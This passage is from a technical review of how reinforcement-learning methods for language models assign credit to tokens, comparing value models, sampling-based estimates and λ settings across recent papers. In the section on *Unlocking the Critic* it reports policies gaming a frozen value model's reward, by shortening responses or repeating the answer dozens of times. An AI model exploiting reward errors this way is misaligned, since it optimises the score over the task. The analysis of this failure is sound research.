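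Extra attempts alone didn't help, so ProVer's gains of 5.4 and 4.3 points over GRPO came from how it used them. The gains depended on choosing the right segment. When Jung and colleagues kept the sampling but picked segments at random instead of using the judge, the larger model averaged 59.7, slightly below plain GRPO. The judge didn't have to be a leading model, since a 9-billion-parameter one gave an average of 62.8.

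ProVer increased the number of generated tokens by 2% to 17%. Updates took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on the search task.

The spread reported for these results comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs. ProVer's credit is also biased because it ignores negative estimates. If a segment makes no difference and the policy succeeds half the time, sampling noise still gives that segment an average bonus of about 0.10.

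### Values in the policy's own probabilities

Two other methods need neither a value network nor extra continuations. They rely on a result about training with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. The best policy under this penalty raises or lowers each token's probability relative to the reference according to the token's advantage, so comparing the two policies' probabilities gives the advantages.

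Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, start from the formula for that best policy:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log Z(s).$$

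$Z(s)$ is hard to calculate, but averaging eliminates it. Average both sides over the tokens that $\pi^*$ might choose. The average of $Q^*$ is the value $V^*(s)$. The average log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, written $\mathrm{KL}(s)$ here. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original one gives the advantage:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

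In plain text generation, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the token's reward plus the value of the next state. With $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of the chosen token, this turns the equation into a recurrence that gives each value from the one before it:

$$V^*(s_{t+1}) = V^*(s_t) + \beta\,\ell_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t) - r_t.$$

For example, suppose the reference policy chooses between a sound step and a false one with equal probability, while the best policy chooses the sound one 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, the two log-ratio terms are +0.24 and −0.46, and the divergence term is 0.10, so the advantage is +0.14 for the sound step and −0.55 for the false one. Weighted by the best policy's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, these average to zero, as advantages should.

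VIMPO trains the policy to satisfy the familiar rule that the advantages along a response add up to the final reward minus the value at the prompt. It substitutes the current policy for the optimal one, estimates the value at the prompt as the group's mean reward, and penalises the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. A second, PPO-style update uses the individual token advantages.

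The derivation assumes that the policy is already optimal for the penalised objective, which isn't true during training. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the log-ratios of an intermediate policy need not correspond to any consistent set of values. The recurrence also assumes that the token alone determines the next state. If a tool's reply is partly random, the equivalence can fail, because the formula would also shift outcomes the policy doesn't control.

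VIMPO's first update gives every token in a response the same credit. The policy and the reference are identical at that point, so every implied advantage is zero, and the gradient of the squared penalty weights each token by the same number, the reward minus the group mean, up to a constant. Tokens get different credit only after training has changed some of their probabilities more than others. These differences arise through the model's shared parameters, as they do in GRPO.

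Kang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Its average score on four benchmarks was 39.5 with VIMPO and 37.4 with GRPO. In shorter runs with a quarter of the training rewards flipped, the scores were 35.9 with VIMPO and 32.2 with GRPO. Each result comes from a single training run, and they did not compare VIMPO with a tuned PPO.

### A group version of the same idea

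GN-IVO, from Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, applies the log-ratio to a whole partial response at once. Its reference policy is the policy from the previous iteration. For the best policy, the log-ratio of a partial response equals its "soft value" minus the logarithm of a constant $Z$ that depends only on the prompt. In units of reward, the soft value is

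$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\right].$$

The soft value is more optimistic than the ordinary value. If the reference policy succeeds 5% of the time from a given text, that text has a soft value of 0.42 when β = 0.2.

GN-IVO avoids calculating $Z$ by sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing them. It cuts them all at the same randomly chosen step, takes the probability ratio of each partial text, and scales the ratios to add up to one. This cancels $Z$, which is the same for all of them. Training moves the scaled ratios towards shares based on the final rewards. Choi and colleagues prove that this recovers the soft values up to a constant, given unlimited data and model capacity.

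At the start of an iteration, the reference policy is a copy of the current policy, so every ratio is 1 and the first gradient step gives every token of a partial response the same weight. Any finer distinctions must come from later steps on the same batch or from averaging over many cuts and groups.

GN-IVO's lead over GRPO on maths is too small to be convincing. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 62.5% against 60.0% on AMC 2023 and 30.0% against 26.6% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem on each test. Its results on open-ended text are better evidence about the effect of finer credit, because Choi and colleagues also tested a version that treats the whole response as one step. For a helpful assistant based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward was 3.37 with step-level training, 2.56 with the one-step version and 2.01 with GRPO. On summaries, which are short, the step-level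 and one-step versions scored about the same.

### Process reward models

A *process reward model* scores the steps of a response, but its scores aren't necessarily values. A model trained on human judgements of correctness should give the false sum in the die problem a low score, even if the policy reliably corrects that mistake and the value barely changes. Other process reward models are trained on the success rates of sampled continuations. These are value models, but they estimate values for the policy that generated the continuations, which may no longer be the policy being trained.

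The Progress Rewards method evaluates steps with a *prover*, a policy different from the one being trained. A step earns a bonus if it raises the prover's chance of success. The prover must be moderately capable, because a very strong one succeeds whether the step was good or bad, and a very weak one fails either way.

Any learned score can be wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit its errors. In Jung and colleagues' comparison with CriticSearch, both methods used the same language model as a judge. Using the judge's labels directly as credit was 2 to 5 points worse than using the judge to choose a segment and then sampling outcomes.

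### When no response succeeds

Sampling outcomes helps only if some of the samples succeed. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested VinePPO and Progress Rewards on a task that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved at the start of training. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint.

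GRPO without division by the standard deviation learned nothing, as expected. VinePPO and Progress Rewards also stayed at zero, even with about five times as much training time. If no continuation succeeds, the estimated value is zero before and after every step, so every advantage is zero. On a graph with three short branches, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all the methods worked and VinePPO needed fewer updates than GRPO.

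Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Progress Rewards two provers that solved the hard graphs 65% and 85% of the time. At least half of the steps now had nonzero advantages, but the policy still failed, and its responses often turned into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too different from the policy being trained.

Easier training examples solved the problem without finer credit assignment. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the unchanged GRPO variant also learned the hard task. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on larger graphs. A mixture of all the sizes worked. The study covers one artificial task and one small model, but VinePPO's formula gives zero advantages on any task where every continuation fails.

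On tasks that the policy rarely solves, VinePPO can get a training signal from failed attempts when GRPO cannot. Suppose whole attempts succeed 1% of the time, but a good opening raises the chance to 20%. If eight attempts all fail, GRPO gives them all zero advantage, even if one began with that opening. Nine continuations sampled from the end of the opening have an 87% chance of including a success, which would let VinePPO reinforce the opening even though the original attempt failed.

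## Whether value models can tell good steps from bad ones

A value model can assign credit correctly only if its predictions rise after good steps and fall after bad ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that ordinary value networks ranked candidate steps little better than chance, and estimated values by sampling instead. Defenders of value models attribute this result to poor training or design, and since 2025 they have built several new kinds of value model.

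### One target for every partial text

All partial texts from one response have the same training target, the final reward, so a value model can learn where the response went wrong only by comparison with other responses.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show how this encourages flat predictions. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar{v}$ the average prediction over a response of $T$ tokens. The usual squared error then splits into two parts:

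$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so for any given average, the loss is lowest when all the predictions are equal. With unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the total loss, because predictions that rise after good steps bring the averages closer to the rewards across many responses. But the loss penalises variation in every response, and the value model benefits from getting the variation right only once it has seen enough similar cases.

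Li and colleagues observed this flattening in PPO training of a 4-billion-parameter model. They estimated true values at 19 points in each response, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. These values often jumped between neighbouring points, but the value model's predictions barely changed. As training went on, the value model became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

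They then trained the value model at only three or four widely spaced points per response, which reduced its error within responses by 11% to 36%, depending on the position. The policy's average on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6, while GRPO scored 39.3. With an 8-billion-parameter model the gain was smaller, from 48.5 to 50.5. When the value model was trained at three randomly placed points, the smaller model averaged only 36.6, so using fewer points doesn't help by itself.

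To judge the false sum in the die problem, a value model must also detect that 1/3 is wrong and predict whether this particular policy will detect the error. To test how much general ability helps, Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict an 8-billion-parameter policy's chance of success from its partial solutions. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. An ordinary value model trained on the policy's own results had an error of 0.067.

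A value model may also detect errors late. In two sample responses from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO's predicted value did not fall at the error that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that produced it. At λ = 0, the verification would therefore get the credit for those steps.

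### A high score without any knowledge of steps

Developers usually judge a value model by its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V_\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

A perfect forecast of every outcome scores 1, and a constant prediction scores 0. But a value model can score well just by recognising which prompts are easy, even if it can't tell good steps from bad ones.

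Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of its prompts and 0.1 on the other half. Its overall success rate is 0.5, so the variance of the reward is 0.25. A value model that distinguishes only between the two kinds of prompt predicts 0.9 or 0.1 at every token. The remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both kinds, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. But because the predictions never change within a response, every token before the last gets an advantage of zero at λ = 0.

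An exact value model can have the same score. The earlier thousand-token example had a single prompt, and the first choice set the chance of success to 0.9 or 0.1. After that choice, exact predictions also explain 64% of the variance, leaving 0.09. The exact model identifies the decisive step, even though it scores the same as a model that contains no information about steps.

*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that explained variance is positive exactly when using the value model as a baseline gives less noisy advantages than using the mean reward. The paper also computes explained variance separately for each prompt's responses, so recognising the prompt doesn't raise a value model's score. A value model could still score well by recognising a wrong final answer once the policy has written it, which would be too late to assign credit to the step that caused it.

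Explained variance and step credit may still improve together in practice. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a method for tool-use tasks that credits each segment of a response with the predicted change in value across it. With both 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, the method overtook PPO at about the point in training where explained variance passed 0.60. But 0.60 can't be a general threshold, because the value model that recognises only prompts also passes it.

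Evidence from value models with privileged information is mixed on whether better value predictions lead to better policies. In *Le Critique*, reward gains were largest where explained variance improved most. But Wei and colleagues compared two value models that explained 97% and 53% of the variance at the last token, and found that policy accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points.

A more direct test compares predictions for partial texts with sampled success rates. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 5,000 partial solutions by a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter policy. PPO's value model was off by 0.161 on average on texts it had not trained on. Predicting the mean reward of 40 responses to the same prompt gave an average error of 0.164, and most of the value model's predictions were close to that mean. Training the value model on the same responses lowered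 its error only to 0.152.

The reference values came from only 20 continuations each, so even an exact prediction of 0.5 would appear to be off by about 0.09. This noise hides some, but not all, of the difference between methods. Chen and colleagues also tried Hista, which replaces the value model with an average of the rewards of responses whose hidden states resemble those of the text being evaluated. In tests on five kinds of task with a larger policy, Hista's error was 0.02 to 0.04 lower than PPO's, although PPO's value model had trained on the same data. PPO's value model had therefore failed to learn some of the information about steps that the responses contained.

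### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied a more basic failure. When they applied standard PPO to long maths reasoning, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. They traced this to two errors in the value model.

One error came from starting the value model as a copy of a reward model, which gives less complete texts lower scores. The value model's predictions therefore tend to rise along a response even when the chance of success doesn't change, and PPO treats each rise as evidence of a good token. If the prediction rises by 0.001 at every token, then with λ = 0.95 an early token gets a false advantage of about +0.02, equal to about 20 such rises. A token ten places from the end gets only about +0.008. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens led the policy to write short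 responses.

The other error came from training the value model with λ = 0.95. At that setting, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the training target 100 tokens before the end of a response. The value model therefore learns mainly from its own predictions, and its errors early in a response persist.

VC-PPO first trains the value model on responses from a fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the value model throughout training but a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a 32-billion-parameter model and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. Yue and colleagues later built VAPO on VC-PPO.

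These repairs remove a bias that depends on a token's position, but the value model may still be unable to compare steps at the same position. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the value model's loss fell quickly and then more slowly during its initial training, and they interpret the slow phase as learning which tokens are advantageous. But the loss would also fall slowly if the model were learning to recognise difficult problems.

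Their tests of the policy's λ are better evidence. With λ = 1, where the value model is only a baseline, the policy scored 29.4%. With λ = 0.99 and 0.95, where advantages depend heavily on predicted changes in value, it scored 41.9% and 41.3%. If those changes had been pure noise, the lower settings should have failed. But Guo and colleagues found that λ = 1 did better than λ = 0.95 in ordinary PPO, so the result may depend on training the value model properly first.

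### Predicting whether the value rises or falls

Wang and colleagues tested a value model at five checkpoints during PPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts. The researchers marked nine positions in every response, from 10% to 90% of its length, and estimated the success rate at each position by having the policy write 128 continuations from it. They then checked whether the value model's prediction and the estimated success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring positions.

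The value model's predictions and the sampled chances of success agreed 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the policy went from the correct statement sin² x = 0 to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. After this step, the sampled chance of success fell by 0.99, but the predicted value rose by 0.04.

The fall below 50% is too large to be explained by a sampling error of a point or two. The true and predicted values may have drifted in different directions. If the true value rises slightly in most intervals and occasionally drops sharply, predictions that mostly drift downward will be wrong more than half the time. The test also gives a change of 0.01 the same weight as one of 0.99, although large changes matter far more for credit assignment.

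Wang and colleagues designed a new value model, TPPO, around a consequence of Bayes' rule. Each token multiplies the odds of success by a factor:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} \cdot \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

The last fraction is how often the policy chooses the token in responses that succeed, divided by how often it does so in responses that fail. In the die problem, the false sum lowers the value from 0.25 to 0.05, so the odds of success fall from 1/3 to 1/19, which multiplies them by about 0.16. If the policy writes the false sum in half of its attempts, the sum appears in 10% of the successful attempts and 63% of the failed ones.

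Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of success start at −1.10, the false sum lowers them by 1.85, and the correction raises them by 5.89. TPPO's value model has the same structure. At each position the network outputs a number $f_\phi(s_i)$, and the predicted value is the sum of all numbers so far, converted to a probability:

$$\hat{V}_t = \sigma\left(\sum_{i \le t} f_\phi(s_i)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

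An ordinary value model produces each prediction from scratch. In TPPO, an output of zero leaves the previous prediction unchanged, so the network can represent a decisive step with one large output that affects every later prediction. TPPO trains on the same final rewards but replaces the squared error with cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities.

The identity holds for any true value function, so it can't tell the network which steps are good. For a response of $T$ tokens, the gradient on the number at position $i$ is

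$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \ge i}\left(\hat{V}_t - R\right),$$

the accumulated error of that prediction and all later ones. Two neighbouring numbers receive nearly identical signals, because their sums differ by a single term. TPPO therefore still depends on comparing many responses to separate a bad step from the harmless one next to it.

To isolate the effect of the design, Wang and colleagues trained three value models for the same fixed policy. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether the sampled value rose or fell, first for all intervals where it changed and then only for those where it changed by more than one standard error.

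| Value model | All nonzero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO | 52.7% | 53.9% |

TPPO's accuracy exceeded chance by only slightly more than sampling error. The gains in policy performance were much larger. The average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 34.6 with PPO to 41.6 with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5 to 45.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO scored 35.4 and 38.5, respectively.

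### Why the policy gained so much

Noise in the sampled values explains only part of why TPPO's accuracy is less than perfect. When the true value is 0.5, the difference between two averages, each over 128 continuations, has a standard error of about 0.06. Where the true value doesn't change, the direction of the sampled change is random, so no value model can predict it.

But during training, about two thirds of the nonzero changes exceeded one standard error, compared with the one third that pure noise would produce. By a rough calculation, at most a quarter of these larger changes were pure noise. An exact value model should therefore predict the direction of well over 80% of them correctly, which means TPPO really is poor at this task.

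The better explanation is that the main policy runs didn't use the predicted changes to assign credit. They used λ = 1, so the value model was only a baseline, and its usefulness depended mainly on how close its predictions were to the true values. On AIME problems, TPPO's value predictions had a lower average error than PPO's at every position Wang and colleagues measured.

From the second checkpoint on, TPPO's advantages also reportedly had the same sign as advantages computed from sampled values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This difference comes mostly from how agreement was measured, so it is weak evidence of better credit assignment. At λ = 1, any predicted value strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage in a successful response and a negative one in a failed response, however bad the prediction is.

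The signs differ mainly when all 128 continuations have the same result as the original response, because the sampled advantage is then exactly zero. The comparison therefore mostly measures how often the outcome was still undecided. At the last checkpoint, the sampled value changed in 67.6% of intervals with TPPO and 48.6% with PPO. This 19.0-point difference almost equals the 19.4-point gain in sign agreement.

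*Start Classifying* (2026) reports another case in which a better baseline improved the policy. Its value model predicts a probability for each of 101 ranges of value and trains on smoothed targets. PPO then uses the average of the predicted distribution, with λ = 1. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%. The ordinary value model had been overconfident about texts that were likely to fail, and the new one's predictions were closer to actual success rates. A value model trained with cross-entropy to predict only success or failure gave 15.5%, so changing the loss wasn't enough by itself.

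TPPO's gains may also be large because the methods it was compared with did badly. Li and colleagues' plain PPO scored 48.5 on the same seven benchmarks with the same 8-billion-parameter base model, above TPPO's 45.9. The two were trained on different problems, so these scores don't show which method is better, but they do show that PPO can do much better than the PPO baseline TPPO was tested against, without TPPO's design. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, TPPO beat PPO by 3.6 points and GRPO by less than one.

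In a smaller experiment that did use predicted changes for credit, Wang and colleagues trained policies with λ = 0.95 and with λ = 0, using whole segments as steps at λ = 0. TPPO again beat PPO. A weak signal can be useful when training averages over many responses and the errors are random. If all changes were the same size, predicting their direction with 53.9% accuracy would give about 8% of the signal that perfect predictions provide, since the share of correct predictions would exceed the share of wrong ones by 7.8 percentage points.

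### Value models that reason before they score

Shan and colleagues think the problem is that an ordinary value model reads a partial text and outputs a number after a single pass through a fixed set of layers. To value the die solution after the false sum, the model must detect the double counting and predict the policy's next moves in that one pass, while the policy can spend thousands of tokens on the same problem.

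They support this with a result from complexity theory. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can compute in a fixed number of parallel stages. Some decision problems have value functions that are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time. If TC⁰ doesn't contain all such problems, as most theorists believe, a one-pass value model can't represent these value functions, although a transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can.

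The theorem concerns specially constructed problems, and nobody has shown that valuing a partial maths solution is one of them. It also allows the written reasoning to grow with the problem, whereas any real value model can write only a limited amount. Still, the theorem suggests that larger one-pass value models may not be much better than smaller ones. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, and at every size the errors varied widely over ten training runs.

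The proposed alternative, GenAC, is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and the policy's recent average reward. The assessment covers the difficulty of the problem, the policy's apparent ability and any errors so far. GenAC then outputs an integer from 0 to 10, which the training code divides by ten.

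GenAC first learns to imitate assessments written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning, where a predicted value $\hat{v}$ receives the reward $1 - (R - \hat{v})^2$, so accurate predictions get the highest reward on average. Its mean squared error was 0.137 after imitation alone and 0.051 after both stages. Reinforcement learning without imitation gave 0.056. Unlike the one-pass value models, GenAC improved steadily with size, even though it trained on no more of the policy's responses than they did. A shortage of training data therefore can't fully explain why the one-pass models didn't improve.

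Shan and colleagues also tested whether the value models could identify the best of several candidate steps, judging each candidate by the success rate of 32 continuations.

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary value model | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary value model did clearly better than chance, unlike the networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested. Differences between candidates may have been easier for it to detect because it had trained on a fixed policy and the candidates averaged about 120 tokens. GenAC did better still, but it missed the best of eight candidates two-thirds of the time. Some of these misses are due to noise, since 32 continuations are often too few to show which of several similar steps is best.

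Better ranking led to only a modest gain in policy performance. The policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9%. Three runs with an ordinary pretrained value model averaged 50.9%, with the best reaching 51.2%, and three GRPO runs averaged 50.0%. Shan and colleagues ran GenAC only once, and nearly all of its lead over the ordinary value model came from two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also used λ = 1, so GenAC's better ranking of steps could help the policy only by providing a better baseline.

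GenAC writes about 300 tokens of assessment for every 120-token segment of a response. Shan and colleagues estimate that each round of training takes 3.8 times as much computation as GRPO, compared with 1.8 times for an ordinary value model. Training time could increase by more than these figures suggest, because the estimate treats generating a token the same as reading one, and generation is usually slower. Assessing a long response at 5 points instead of 33 would reduce the estimate to 2.1 times GRPO's computation, but they did not train a policy that way.

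## Whether the benefit comes from crediting tokens or from reducing noise

Policies trained with TPPO's value model improved a great deal, even though the model was barely better than chance at judging steps. An improved policy therefore doesn't prove that the value model credited the right tokens.

Both of a value model's jobs, serving as a baseline and crediting tokens, reduce noise, but accurate crediting can remove far more of it.

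Two kinds of experiment can separate the effect of crediting tokens from that of reducing noise. One improves the value model while keeping λ at 1, so any gain must come from the better baseline. The other lowers λ while keeping the value model the same, so any change must come from using the model's predictions for credit. Most published results instead compare PPO with GRPO, which doesn't separate the two effects.

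### Open-Reasoner-Zero

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with plain PPO, using λ = 1 and a 0/1 reward. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH500 and 55.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek had trained the same base model with GRPO and reported 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%.

Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But each of their steps used 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 prompts, whereas each step of DeepSeek's main R1-Zero run used 512. If DeepSeek also trained the smaller model with batches of 512, Hu and colleagues used 1.6 times as many responses in total.

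The two models also learned from different problems, and Hu and colleagues didn't train a version without a value model. With 64 responses per prompt, the average reward of the other 63 is already a good estimate of how hard the prompt is, so a value model could improve on it only by tracking how the expected reward changes within a response. The experiment shows that PPO can match GRPO with a value model that doesn't credit individual tokens, but not that the value model helped.

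They did compare λ = 1 with λ = 0.95. At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable. But λ = 0.95 gives the final reward almost no weight for tokens more than 100 from the end, so this run tested relying almost entirely on the value model. A mixture in which the reward kept half its weight, for example, might have behaved quite differently.

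### What a value model may know

A value model can use *privileged information* that the policy never gets, such as the reference answer. This adds no bias to a baseline as long as the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far, because the baseline's contribution to the policy gradient still averages to zero. A reference answer meets this condition because it is fixed before the policy writes anything. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it because the policy samples those responses separately.

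The rest of the same response does not qualify as an input to the baseline. Suppose the value model for the die problem had access, after step 1, to whether the false sum comes later. For responses with the false sum, the baseline would be 0.05 instead of 0.25 and the average advantage would be zero instead of −0.20, so training would no longer discourage the false sum. If a value model were given the response's own reward, it could predict that reward perfectly, and every advantage would be zero.

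Neither kind of permitted information would improve an ideal value model's predictions. The prompt already determines the reference answer, and other samples from the same policy don't affect how this response will end. Qi and colleagues make this point about reference answers and scoring rubrics. The information helps real value models, which may be unable to work out the answer in a single pass. Sudoku is the clearest case, because a value model without the solution must nearly solve the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, while one with the solution can compare the grid against it.

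### Better baselines at λ = 1

*Le Critique* comes closest to isolating the baseline's effect. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison trained a 4-billion-parameter model with λ = 1 throughout, and compared an ordinary value model with one given privileged information, using the same training settings and hardware for both. The privileged information could therefore help the policy only by making the advantages less noisy.

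The privileged value model gave the highest training reward in all four comparisons. On Reasoning Gym, a mixture of generated puzzles, it received the correct answer as input. It did only slightly better than the ordinary value model there, with either one or eight responses per prompt. With eight, both value models beat the group mean. On CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's inputs or outputs, the privileged value model received the other three responses in the group and their rewards. The group mean did slightly better than the ordinary value model on this task but worse than the privileged one.

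On Sudoku, which the policy solves one cell per turn, the ordinary value model did much worse than the group mean, but the privileged one, which was given the solved grid, overtook the group mean. So the baseline alone can determine whether a value model hurts or helps training. The comparison with the group mean is less fair than the one between value models, because the runs with a value model used 1.5 to 2 times as many GPUs for the same number of responses. The reported scores are also training rewards rather than results on new tasks.

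The same paper tests a cheaper repair, called TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,\bar{R}_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t).$$

Here $\bar{R}_{\text{others}}$ is the mean reward of the group's other responses. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, the training code moves it towards the value that would have best predicted that batch's rewards. The new weight applies only from the next batch on, because a baseline that depended on its own response's reward would break the condition above.

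TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks, including formal proofs in Lean. It beat the group mean on two, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. Yet $\rho$ settled at its highest level on Sudoku, so by then the value model predicted rewards well. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison suspect that the ordinary value model hurt training early, when a badly fitted baseline slowed the policy's first improvements.

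### A value model in place of the grader

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, went further and removed the grader partway through training. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and its value model with ordinary PPO on 563,200 graded responses, then froze the value model and trained the policy for at least 300 more steps. In those steps, the value model's prediction at the end of each response determined the reward, and its earlier predictions served as the baseline.

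The experiment set λ to 1, so each token's advantage was $\hat{r} - V_\phi(s_t)$, where $\hat{r}$ is the single reward for the whole response. It therefore tests whether a value model can judge whole responses, including those that hit the length limit before giving an answer, rather than whether it can assign credit to individual tokens.

After 300 steps, this policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with a grader. The starting policy already scored 40.0%, so both gains were small, and each score comes from one checkpoint. The result was stronger with a tighter length limit that cut off about half of the responses. With this limit, training on the value model's rewards gave an average validation score of 47.6% over the run, compared with 46.6% for PPO with a grader.

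Li and colleagues also measured how well the value model ranked attempts at different lengths. The table gives the chance that it scored a successful attempt above a failed one, both when the two attempts could come from different problems and when they came from the same problem.

| Tokens read | Any two attempts | Attempts at the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
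| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens, differences between problems accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the value model's predictions, so the predictions barely distinguished between attempts at the same problem. At that stage the value model did the job of a group mean, and credit based on changes in its predictions would have been close to arbitrary. A better value model might not have helped, because if the first 256 tokens of an attempt rarely determine its outcome, even exact values couldn't rank attempts much better than chance.

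The experiment also shows that a policy trained to raise a value model's predictions can exploit the model's errors. The frozen model gave longer responses lower scores even when they were equally correct. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward in an earlier version of the set-up, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps and validation accuracy fell by 17 points.

Correcting for length but keeping a continuous score produced the opposite problem. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with a grader, then fell to 16.2%. By then a typical response stated its answer 68 times. Training became stable only when a threshold turned the corrected score into a 0/1 reward, so that a response above the threshold gained nothing from a higher score.

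This is relevant to low values of λ, where predictions also replace observed rewards, although ordinary PPO keeps correcting the value model with new outcomes.

### Small departures from λ = 1

Several earlier studies compared λ = 1 with 0.95 and concluded that bootstrapping is harmful. *Le Critique* instead compares λ = 1 with 0.999888, on Reasoning Gym. Over 8,192 tokens, the lower setting still gives the final reward about 40% of its full weight at the first token. The lower setting clearly raised the policy's reward with both the ordinary and the privileged value model.

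Only λ changed, so this gain came from using predicted changes in value for credit. The gain was an average over two runs on one set of tasks, but it fits well with the earlier failures at λ = 0.95. Together, the results suggest that a value model can be accurate enough to improve credit assignment when combined with the final reward, yet too inaccurate to replace that reward.

The length-dependent rule in *VAPO* follows from a choice about how far ahead credit should look. In GAE, the weights on successive changes in value are $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on, which add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. VAPO sets this sum to a fixed share α of the response length $L$:

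$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

With its α of 0.05, a response of 1,000 tokens gets λ = 0.98 and a window of about 50 tokens. A response of 20,000 tokens gets λ = 0.999 and a window of about 1,000. A fixed λ of 0.95 would give both a window of 20 tokens.

The rule scored 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than the fixed λ of 0.95. VAPO reports no run with its full recipe at λ = 1, so the gain measures only the benefit of a longer window over a very short one. The closest evidence on λ = 1 comes from VAPO's predecessor, VC-PPO, which did much better at λ = 0.99 than at 1.

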